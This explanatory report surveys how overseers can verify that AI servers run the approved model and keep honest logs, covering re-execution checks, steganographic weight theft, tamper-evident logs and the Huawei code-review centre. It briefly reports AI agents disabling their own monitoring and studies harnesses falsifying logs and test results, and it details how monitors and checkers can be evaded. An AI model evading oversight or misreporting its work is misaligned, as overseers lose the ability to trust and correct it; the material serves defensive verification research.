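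In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit quantization, in which a provider saves memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Within 300 tokens, about the length of one short reply, it separated the 4-bit model from the 16-bit one almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A subtler way to save memory, storing the model's working data on earlier text in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect on the smaller models.

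Detection was weaker when the checker had to accept several kinds of honest machine. With both A100 and H200 GPUs allowed, the basic method could not reliably detect when the largest model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a planted bug that made 1% of tokens a random choice between the two most likely. The method detected both faults when the checker's hardware and software matched the provider's. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps also improved detection.

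The results from one legitimate set-up differed so much from the others that the team left it out of the main baseline. It ran the largest model in a different serving program, and its largest differences were about as large as those caused by 8-bit quantization. An overseer has to decide how much variation still counts as the same model before any test can settle whether the operator is running it.

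Comparing the model's intermediate calculations is faster and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. But the operator could write any text, then run it through the correct model and hand over matching calculations. The comparison therefore shows only that someone ran the text through the right model, not that the model wrote it.

### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

An intruder who controls a model's server can steal the weights even if the server can send out nothing but replies. The intruder chooses among plausible tokens so that the choices encode the weights, and an accomplice posing as a customer can decode them from the replies. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text is called steganography.

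Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much hidden data an intruder could still get past a checker. The intruder can hide one bit at a position where the checker would accept either of two tokens, and nothing where it would accept only one. A position with A acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ A bits, and the sum over all positions is the limit for the whole reply, whatever the hiding method. Without a checker, each token could carry about 16 bits, because a model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from.

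The team tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen models, the larger with 30 billion. They used 500 real user prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the checker left less than 0.5% of the information capacity, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In the team's example, an intruder without a checker to evade could steal a 1 TB model in about a day from a service that sends out about 1 TB a day. The checker would stretch the theft to more than 200 days, by which time the owner may have found the intruder or replaced the model.

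The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result: below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract, and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. It presents the results only as graphs, with no table of figures to show which rate is correct. For 500-token replies from an honest server, the first rate would mean up to five wrongly flagged tokens per reply, and the second would mean about one wrongly flagged token in every 20 replies.

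The limit holds only under five assumptions, which Rinberg and colleagues set out in an appendix:

- The checking server runs its code correctly.
- The log correctly records every message between users and the model's server, and nobody can alter it later.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which replies the checker picks.
- The checking server is not itself a way to steal the weights.
- The intruder can't choose or bias the random numbers.

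The second assumption is the logging claim, so re-execution can't prove that claim. The last assumption is easy to overlook, but without it an intruder could try seeds until an honest-looking reply happened to contain the right bits, and that reply would pass every check.

### Evidence that builds up over many replies

A patient thief can keep each reply within the normal range, so the checker has to combine evidence from many replies. But over months of checking, harmless anomalies will also accumulate. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a method that can run indefinitely with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

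The method works like a series of fair bets. Suppose that at most 10% of honest replies contain a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily. The checker starts with a stake of 1. At the largest bet the method allows, a reply with such a mismatch multiplies the stake by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. The checker raises the alarm if the stake reaches 200, which has at most a 0.5% chance of ever happening on honest traffic. The other half of the 1% limit on false alarms allows for error in measuring the honest rate. The full method runs seven of these betting games, each with a different definition of a large mismatch, and averages their stakes.

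The researchers tested the method on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. When the intruder did not know the seed, the method detected every simulated theft, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An intruder who knew the seed was much harder to detect, because they could hide bits only at near-ties between tokens, where honest machines also disagree. At 0.026 bits per token, the method caught that intruder every time on one model, typically after 85 replies. On another model, it caught nothing within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest runs of that model disagreed so often.

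At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a 1 TB model would take about three years on a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, assuming four bytes per token. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 30 replies of the average length in that test. The method therefore protects the weights much better than small secrets.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the rule from Rinberg and colleagues, which sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous. It flagged nearly every honest run and missed every thief who did not know the seed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues did not specify when to raise an alarm, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to raise one at the first dangerous token. A run of 250 replies can contain 70,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about seven false flags.

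The 1% guarantee assumes that users keep sending similar prompts and that the operator changes neither the model nor the serving software. After any such change, the checker has to measure the honest rate again, during a period when it has other reasons to trust the server. The tests also ran one request at a time, whereas a busy service processes many together. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored all three studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

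### How many replies to check

Suppose the operator has altered a share f of all replies, and the checker picks n at random. Each picked reply is unaltered with probability 1 − f, so all n are unaltered with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The checker therefore catches at least one altered reply with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 0.1% and n is 3,000, then 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05, and the chance of catching one is about 95%.

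| Share of replies altered | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 26% |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 0.3% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of replies, so a company that serves a billion requests a day needs no more checks than one that serves a million. Sampling can therefore detect a widespread change, such as a substituted model, with little computation. But it is nearly useless against a single altered reply, which may be all an attacker needs if the reply contains, say, a harmful command to another computer.

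The formula assumes that the log is complete, that the checker recognises every altered reply it picks, and that the picks are random. If the checker recognises only half of the altered replies, the 95% falls to 78%. The operator must also be unable to learn which replies will be checked while it can still change them. If the operator's own data determine the sample, the operator can falsify a result, see which parts the checker would examine, and try again until the sample misses the falsified part. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this on GPT-2, a small older model, and found that each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

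False alarms are also a problem. At f = 0.1%, a checker who tests 3,000 replies should expect three altered ones. If 1% of honest replies also fail the test, there will be about 30 false alarms, and a dishonest operator can claim that the three real alarms are false too.

### Matching every bit

A mismatch between the two machines would be much harder to explain away if their outputs could match bit for bit. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that they usually can. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran unmodified serving software on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave bit-identical results, except with a few GPU programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

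To repeat a calculation exactly, the checker needs to know the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the operator split the model across GPUs, and the software versions. It also needs the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processed together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log just one extra number for each step.

The checker doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces each of the GPU's rounding steps. For one type of layer in a model with 4 billion weights, its results exactly matched those of four GPU types. For the more complicated attention layers, it matched all 71 million intermediate values on a 4,000-token sequence.

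The emulator also reproduces calculations by NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS library. Cankaya used an NVIDIA interface to list which GPU program the library selects for each matrix size, and matched each program to one of four orders of addition. An overseer could therefore detect a change to the library's arithmetic without reading its source. A change that only copied data elsewhere wouldn't alter the outputs, so this check would miss it. On H100s, cuBLAS sometimes chose another family of closed programs for texts shorter than 250 tokens, and the emulator doesn't yet cover those.

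Exact matching needs little hardware if the checker re-runs only a sample of requests. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day through a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three large server processors, or perhaps 30 with the overhead of emulation. However, the emulator doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts, a design used by most leading models in which only part of the model runs for each token. Any update to the operator's software can also change the rounding, so someone has to keep the emulator in step with it.

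Other researchers prevent the variation from arising. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, a set of GPU programs that fix the order of additions. Its matrix layers produced identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a method that uses whole numbers to avoid rounding differences. It gave the same result on ARM and x86-64, the two main families of processor. Both approaches simplify checking, but the operator has to adopt one of them in the system that serves customers.

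### Proofs instead of a second run

A checker who re-runs a model needs a copy of its weights, which an AI company may refuse to hand over. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could instead show mathematically that it ran the model correctly, while revealing nothing about the weights.

Producing a cryptographic proof of a model's computation is slow. Karvonen and colleagues report that the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation. A newer system took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion weights. They cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. That estimate may be too high for checking, because the reply already exists and a single pass could cover all of it. If such a pass took 803 seconds, 28 GPUs could produce 3,000 proofs in a day. An AI company could afford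 that, but the largest models have many times more weights than the ones tested.

Lim and Yong reduce the computation needed by proving only part of each calculation. Their system divides a pass through a model with 70 billion weights into 163 chunks. The operator must commit to the values at every chunk boundary before the system chooses which chunks to prove. Proving five chunks took 1,259 seconds, and the checker then took 46 seconds to verify them without needing the model's weights. But the first and last chunks are always proved, so the system chose only three of the other 161 at random. A single false chunk among those 161 would have a 1.9% chance of being chosen, and an overseer would need 160 separate audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it.

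This system is not claimed to keep the weights secret. Its proof also covers a whole-number version of the model, and in a test on Wikipedia text, a version of this kind matched the original's top choice at only about 85% of positions. Unless the company serves the whole-number version to its customers, the proof covers a noticeably different model from the one they use.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs much less computation. The operator publishes a short tag that commits it to all the model's intermediate values, and the checker later asks to see some of them, concentrating on the layers that most affect the answer. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the operator's running time, and the checker's work came to 0.12% of the running time. The tag stops the operator from changing the values afterwards but, as Baser and colleagues acknowledge,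 doesn't establish where they came from. The chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which values the checker asks for. The scheme also needs a trusted party to set it up.

### What a matching reply can't rule out

A checker that used the operator's compiler and chips could reproduce a compiler bug or the effects of a hidden circuit, so both machines could give the same wrong answer. The XLA bug that degraded Claude in 2025 occurred on TPUs, so a check on GPUs would probably have revealed that the most likely tokens were missing. Different hardware is better for finding such faults, but it adds rounding differences that can hide small changes. Cankaya's emulator could ease this tradeoff because it reproduces the GPU's normal rounding in separately written software, and it would not reproduce a fault unless someone had built that fault into it.

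A re-run also checks only the work that the operator reported. An operator could run a second, unapproved model on spare GPUs, and every logged reply would still match its re-run. Cankaya found that a re-run can sometimes reveal extra work done in the same batch as a logged request, because a different batch size usually changes the rounding. But some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, and prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens often show no difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek now uses GPU programs whose results never depend on batch size. These programs make replies easier to reproduce, but they also stop extra work in a batch from changing the rounding, so a re-run can't detect it this way.

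Checking the text also doesn't stop data from leaving by other routes. Rinberg and colleagues list several in an appendix, including a developer's account, a stolen backup and a message encoded in small delays between tokens. A competitor can also train a copy of the model on its unaltered replies, which would all pass the check.

Finally, the model itself may be the problem. If training has taught it to deceive users or insert flaws in code, or if its weights contain a back door, the second machine will reproduce the same behaviour. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the case in which revealing its own weights is the model's intended behaviour. Re-execution supports the weight-integrity claim, that the replies came from the tested weights, but the evidence that those weights are safe comes only from the tests.

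### How much of the checker must be auditable

Re-execution still requires trusting a stack, because the checking machine has its own compiler, driver, firmware and chip, but the overseer can choose a smaller and simpler one. The checker can be slow because it handles a few thousand requests a day, while the operator's system has to be fast enough for millions of customers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest building the checker with simple code, ordinary processors or a trusted execution environment, and giving it almost no connection to the outside. They also suggest using several checking servers run by separate teams.

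The code that picks the sample and compares the results has to be auditable, because a hidden change there could make the checker report a match every time. This code can be very small, and the core of the DiFR score takes fewer than ten lines. The code that runs the model is far larger, but a fault in it matters less. An accidental fault would normally cause mismatches and attract attention. To hide cheating, a fault would have to turn the correct answer into the operator's false one.

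The overseer can make that harder by keeping the operator's answer away from the machine that re-runs the model. A small trusted computer sends that machine the request, receives its result and compares it with the operator's answer. The DiFR method needs the logged text as input, so in that case the small computer can withhold the seed instead. The machine that re-runs the model could then contain closed firmware, provided that it can't communicate with the operator and its supplier hasn't planted the same change in both it and the operator's machine. An overseer who suspects NVIDIA should therefore check an NVIDIA system on another supplier's hardware.

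What the checker needs also depends on who runs it. Rinberg and colleagues designed theirs for an AI company defending itself against an intruder. The company can use its own staff and its own copy of the weights. A regulator who suspects the company needs a checker that the company doesn't control, and either access to the weights or a proof that makes access unnecessary. Customers of open-weight models can check their provider more easily, because they can download the weights themselves. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone can send such a provider requests at temperature zero, where no seed is needed, and compare the replies with those of a trusted copy. Such checks seem worthwhile, because some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in how the model used its tools.

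### Recording a data centre's traffic

Rival governments would have more trouble agreeing on a checker, because neither would trust the other's machines or want to reveal its models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues address this problem in *Verifying international agreements on AI*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND. They propose six layers of verification, so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. Some layers rely on security features in the chips, others on separate monitoring devices or on people, such as whistleblowers.

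A network tap is a device of the second kind. It copies the traffic on a cable, and stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. Combined with re-execution, a tap could work like this:

1. Taps copy everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers.
2. They send the foreign inspectors only hashes of the traffic, while the owner keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a guarded room inside the data centre.
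4. Machines in that room re-run the recorded work and confirm that it produces the recorded traffic.

This arrangement depends much less on the servers' software. A corrupt driver or management controller could change what a server sends, but not what the tap has already recorded. The taps have to be trustworthy, so designers want them to be simple, with fixed functions and no software to attack. Each government could also build its own machines for the guarded room and compare their results.

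The check is weakest where the re-run doesn't fully reproduce the original traffic. Cankaya notes that steganography can hide messages even when inspectors see all the traffic, and that statistical methods limit how much can be hidden but don't eliminate it. This is the main reason to want exact matches here. Exact matches are harder to achieve for training than for serving, because more of the GPU programs used in training add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can replace those programs, as DeepSeek has done, but a treaty would have to require it.

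Inspectors would also have to watch for radio signals or changes in power use that carry data past the taps. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, since a random memory error and a deliberate violation can look the same at first. Even then, inspectors would learn nothing from the taps about an undeclared data centre.

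## Keeping logs that a compromised machine cannot rewrite

Re-running a sample of logged replies cannot detect a reply that the operator left out of the log. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how to detect changes made to a log after its entries are written. It is harder to detect an entry that was false from the start or never written, because that takes evidence that the logging machine did not produce.

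### Three ways a log can be wrong

Suppose an AI agent sends email for a law firm and its software keeps a log of the messages. The software might record an approval that nobody gave or leave a message out, or somebody might edit an entry the next day. A reliable log needs entries that were true when written, with none missing and none changed since. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditors already test for truth and completeness separately.

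Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some systems and from August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approves every external email".

### A chain of three entries

A hash chain exposes later changes by feeding each entry's hash into the next one. This example shortens the hashes to two characters:

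| Entry | What the hash covers | Original hash | Hash after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens contract | Entry 1 | 4f | 4f |
| 2. Agent emails contract to a rival firm | Entry 2 and the hash before it | a9 | 73 |
| 3. Agent closes task | Entry 3 and the hash before it | 1c | d0 |

An overseer who saved the last hash, 1c, can recalculate the chain from the edited log, get d0 instead, and know that something has changed. That one saved hash is enough to detect a change to any of the three entries, and would also be enough for a log of three million.

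If nobody has saved the latest hash outside the machine, an intruder can edit an earlier entry, recalculate the hashes and leave a log that passes its own check. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, which therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to separate storage. The paper acknowledges that only such a copy would expose a rewrite of the whole log. Entries added since the last copy remain unprotected.

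A secret key makes rewriting harder, because nobody can calculate a valid hash without it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in ten-entry logs protected this way. The check caught every attempt. But the simulated attackers didn't have the key, and an intruder who takes over the logging machine will often find it there.

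### Keys that the machine destroys

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with this problem by having the machine destroy each key after one use:

1. Before logging starts, the machine shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry, it extends the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate a tag for the newest hash.
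3. It then hashes the key to produce the next one and erases the old key.

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds key 501. The intruder can hash it to get key 502 but can't reverse the hash to recover key 500, and so can't forge any of the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check the tags. The scheme also encrypts each entry, so the intruder can't read the old ones.

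The intruder can still delete old entries but can't forge replacements, so the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next reads the log. As Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge, cryptography can't prevent deletion. Preventing it requires a medium nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

They also say that nothing protects entries written after the takeover. The machine still has valid keys, so whatever the intruder makes it write passes every check. The intruder could log a fake attack several hours after the real one. An investigator would then date the takeover too late and believe false entries written in between.

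A dishonest operator is harder to guard against than an intruder, because the operator controls the machine from the first log entry. The operator could keep every key instead of erasing it, then rewrite the whole log before the trusted machine collects it. Schneier and Kelsey suggest having machines regularly record one another's latest hashes, which would expose the rewrite if at least one of the other machines was outside the operator's control.

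### Public logs and Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain can require working through every entry between it and a saved hash. A Merkle tree shortens this by combining hashes in pairs. If four entries have hashes a, b, c and d, the log's operator hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d to get cd. Hashing ab with cd gives a single hash for the whole log, called the tree head.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies only a and cd. The checker hashes entry 2 to get b, combines it with a to get ab, combines that with cd, and compares the result with the published tree head. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that a hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event was among 80 million, while their tree needed 3 KB.

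The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies how it works. A log's operator can also prove that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. For 80 million entries, that proof contains at most 28 hashes.

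These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check an entry can alter it without being caught. The operator could also show one tree to auditors and another to everyone else, and each would pass its own checks. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* describes a remedy in which independent organisations, called witnesses, confirm that they have all seen the same log. A user can insist on confirmation from several of them. But witnesses don't examine the entries, so they can't tell whether a firmware release listed in the log is legitimate.

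Certificate Transparency also discourages missing entries, because browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging. The companies that issue certificates therefore have a strong reason to log them all. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* counted 16 issuers in one week that had mishandled a change of logs and produced certificates that some or all major browsers rejected.

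An AI operator could copy this idea by having its mail server reject any agent's email that lacks proof of logging. The agent then couldn't send an unlogged email unless it could bypass that server.

### Why a valid log can still mislead

Most designs for AI agents' logs have no such rule. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

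Zhao proves that sealing a log more securely cannot reveal what the agent left out of it. Suppose an agent sends emails a and b with approval and c without it, and omits c from its log. The log is then identical to the one it would have written if it had never sent c. Any test that reads only this log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can never safely confirm that every email had approval. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's hashes don't change this, because they are also identical in both cases. The proof assumes that the agent may omit entries but never invents them, and inventing them would make the log even less reliable.

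In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a real agent harness, the program that calls tools for the model and usually writes the log as well. They then made the harness falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's verification.

Reading logs carefully is a poor substitute for protecting them from alteration. In a test where each altered log contained one change, the AI reader that best distinguished altered logs from genuine ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the genuine ones. Another AI reader flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the genuine ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the genuine ones.

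Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, failed to log tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When a model's reply contained several calls, or one with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

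### Records kept somewhere else

The simplest remedy is to send each entry to another machine as soon as it exists. Schneier and Kelsey consider their own scheme useful only where there is no fast, reliable link to such a machine. They mention an early version by Clifford Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the printed entries. Today the receiver is usually a log server that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change old ones, so corrupt firmware on the AI server can't alter an entry once it has arrived. The AI server can still send false entries or stop sending, so the receiver should number the entries it gets and raise an alarm if they stop arriving.

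Whether the logs can be trusted depends partly on who runs the server that receives them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log controlled by the operator still requires trust in the operator. If the log server has the same administrators and passwords as the AI server, an intruder who compromises one may also compromise the other. The AI system also needs to be kept from accessing the log server. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

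A system that records events directly provides better evidence. A gateway through which all of a server's traffic must pass can record each message without relying on the server to report it, much like the network taps proposed for checking computation under treaties. The gateway must be able to read the messages, because if the server encrypts them first, the gateway can record only their size, timing and destination. It also can't record anything that stays inside the server.

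Dai and colleagues recorded both the traffic between the harness and the model and the processes and file changes on the machine. This second record exposed all 28 falsified logs that had passed the hash-chain check. In a stricter test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

The researchers also built a harness that changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model. The record of the model's traffic contained the same false pass. The other record showed that the test program had ended with an error, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

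Dai and colleagues used separate database accounts and network restrictions enforced by the operating system to keep the harness away from the second record. These measures protect the record against a faulty or malicious harness, but an intruder who controlled the kernel through a driver flaw could bypass both. An overseer worried about drivers and firmware therefore needs the second record on a separate machine. The model's provider may already keep such a record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their record exactly. The provider's copies help a customer who rents a model, but not an overseer who suspects the provider.

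### Matching two sets of records

An invented case from Zhao shows how an overseer can use several records. A firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before an agent sends it. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records outgoing email. The agent's log has a valid hash chain and lists three such emails for March, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account.

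| Email | Agent's log | Approval server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed | Approved beforehand | Sent, same recipient and file | Met the policy |
| 2 | Listed, with a confirmation in the agent's own chat window | No approval, and the log is complete | Sent | Broke the policy |
| 3 | Listed, with no approval named | Log for that hour lost | Sent | Cannot be decided |
| 4 | Missing | No approval | Sent | Cannot be decided |

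Email 2 alone disproves the firm's claim that all of March's emails met the policy. The chat confirmation doesn't change this, because the agent's own software wrote that record. Email 4 is more suspicious but is weaker evidence, since a person may have used the same account. Determining whether the agent sent it would require the gateway to record which program sent each message.

The overseer has to match individual emails, not just totals. If the agent had also invented an entry for an email it never sent, both records would list four emails. Checking each email on the gateway's list against the agent's log finds the one missing from the log, and checking each log entry against the gateway's list finds the invented one.

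Totals are more useful for work that never leaves the server, such as a second, unapproved model running on spare GPUs. Suppose a server with eight GPUs draws 2 kilowatts when idle, and each busy GPU adds 0.75 kilowatts. The log for one day accounts for 120 hours of GPU work, so the server should have used 24 × 2 + 120 × 0.75 = 138 kilowatt-hours. If a meter on the power cable reads 168 kilowatt-hours, the extra 30 are enough for 40 hours of unlogged GPU work. Real jobs vary in how much power they draw, so this method might reveal a hidden model that ran all night but not one that produced only one reply.

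### How outsiders could crash GPU monitoring

Operators usually get figures on GPU activity from the GPUs themselves, which is convenient but relies on the driver and firmware. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, for example, collects each GPU's power use, workload, temperature and errors and passes them to monitoring systems. On 28 July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that let outsiders crash the tool without logging in, and rated its severity 8.2 out of 10. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) brought the research behind the disclosure to wider attention in October.

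Researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose exporters anyone on the internet could reach without a password. Between March and May, those servers, which belonged to nearly 300 organisations, reported more than 12,000 GPUs, including H100s and B300s. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the feature containing the flaw. The researchers first blamed operators for misconfiguring the tool, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official version. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists versions up to 4.8.2 as affected and dates the patches to the day of NVIDIA's disclosure.

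This failure was in an ordinary program that runs well above the firmware and whose source code NVIDIA publishes. An operator could have had fully audited drivers and firmware and still lost its GPU readings because it had left a monitoring tool open to the internet. A crash wouldn't alter readings already stored elsewhere, but it would leave a gap during which GPUs could work unobserved. An overseer who relies on these readings should require the operator to explain any gap, and check it against readings from a power meter that doesn't depend on the server's software.

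## Opening closed code to inspection, in public or in confidence

Anyone could have looked for the flaw in NVIDIA's GPU monitoring tool, because NVIDIA publishes the tool's source code. Outsiders can't read the source code of the company's GPU firmware or its final code generator. Customers must take a maker's word about closed code unless the maker publishes it, shows it to a few reviewers who agree to keep it secret, or hires a laboratory to examine it and sign a report.

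### What each arrangement lets people check

Reading source code helps an overseer only if the server is running that same code. To confirm this, someone has to build the source with the maker's build tools and compare the result with the file the maker ships. Someone also has to check that the server loaded that file, which attestation can help with.

| Arrangement | Who can read the source | Can a reader match it to the shipped file? | What everyone else gets |
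|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Yes, if the build is reproducible | The same access |
| Confidential review | Chosen reviewers | Yes, if the maker also hands over its build tools | The reviewers' conclusions |
| Laboratory review | One laboratory | Yes, if the laboratory builds the file itself | A short signed report |
| The maker's word | The maker's staff | No outsider can | A statement |

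Publishing the code is the best of these options for an overseer who trusts nobody, because people with no connection to the maker or to each other can repeat the work. But it doesn't guarantee either comparison. In a confidential review, the public has to trust the reviewers, and the reviewers depend on the maker for everything they see.

### The British centre that examined Huawei's code

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. The government wanted to manage the risk from equipment that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was supplying for Britain's phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked its independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. A board oversaw the work, with the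 head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

The reviewers had Huawei's source code, its equipment and working copies of several operators' networks to test it on. Their first attempt to match the source code to the shipped software, in 2011, failed. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) attributes the failure to a team at Huawei's headquarters, which had been sending the centre only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide all the code and the systems used to build it, and it appears to have provided the full code since 2017.

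Although the centre had the full code, the HCSEC Oversight Board said in its 2019 report that it could not be confident British networks were running the code the centre had examined. Huawei was using outdated build tools, some of which gave different results each time, and the centre could not recreate many of Huawei's build systems. By then the centre had managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

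The centre had verified eight product builds by the end of 2019. It accepted files that were equivalent but not identical if Huawei could explain the differences. Each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a routine result of Huawei's normal build process. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) also counts eight builds for 2020 and records Huawei's promise to cover every official release for British operators from that December.

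The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as its reviewers saw more. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, offered "only limited assurance".

| Board's report | Matching source to shipped software | The board's judgement |
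|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not yet achieved | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017–18 | One product | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | Four pilot products, with checks unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight builds | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | Eight builds during 2020 | No overall improvement in quality |

The 2016 reviewers therefore reached their reassuring verdict with apparently incomplete source code and without having matched any of it to a shipped product. Before relying on a favourable report from a confidential review, an overseer should ask about both points.

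The later verdicts did not result from finding a back door. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred flaws and other problems, many of them basic programming errors, and the NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment that forced operators to take what the board called extraordinary action. Huawei's repair added a command that switched off other protections. The company's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) reasonably stressed the finding about state interference, but that finding offers only limited reassurance. An expert quoted in IT World Canada's *U.K. report find Huawei’s software development still creates security risks* pointed out that nobody can be certain whether a flaw is deliberate, and that the unreliable builds would make back doors hard to find.

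The board also warned in 2019 that a successful match is not evidence of the code's quality or security. Wheeler's compiler test has the same limit.

### What a review like this needs

The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019. That year they completed 42 product reviews, but they had to examine five versions of one 5G base station because Britain's four operators used different ones. Huawei said the versions came from a single worldwide product, but the centre had no evidence of that, so it could not use reviews done in other countries. Reviewers of NVIDIA's firmware would face a similar difficulty with each new release.

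Reviewers also need to be free to choose what they examine. In 2020 a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose, and the board insisted that this not happen again. Six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre requested that year arrived late, though the board found no harm to the centre's work.

The centre's role shrank after the United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology. Huawei began replacing parts as a result, and the NCSC feared that the centre could no longer give enough assurance about the new products. In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. A confidential review of an AI chip could also become obsolete if the maker changed its suppliers.

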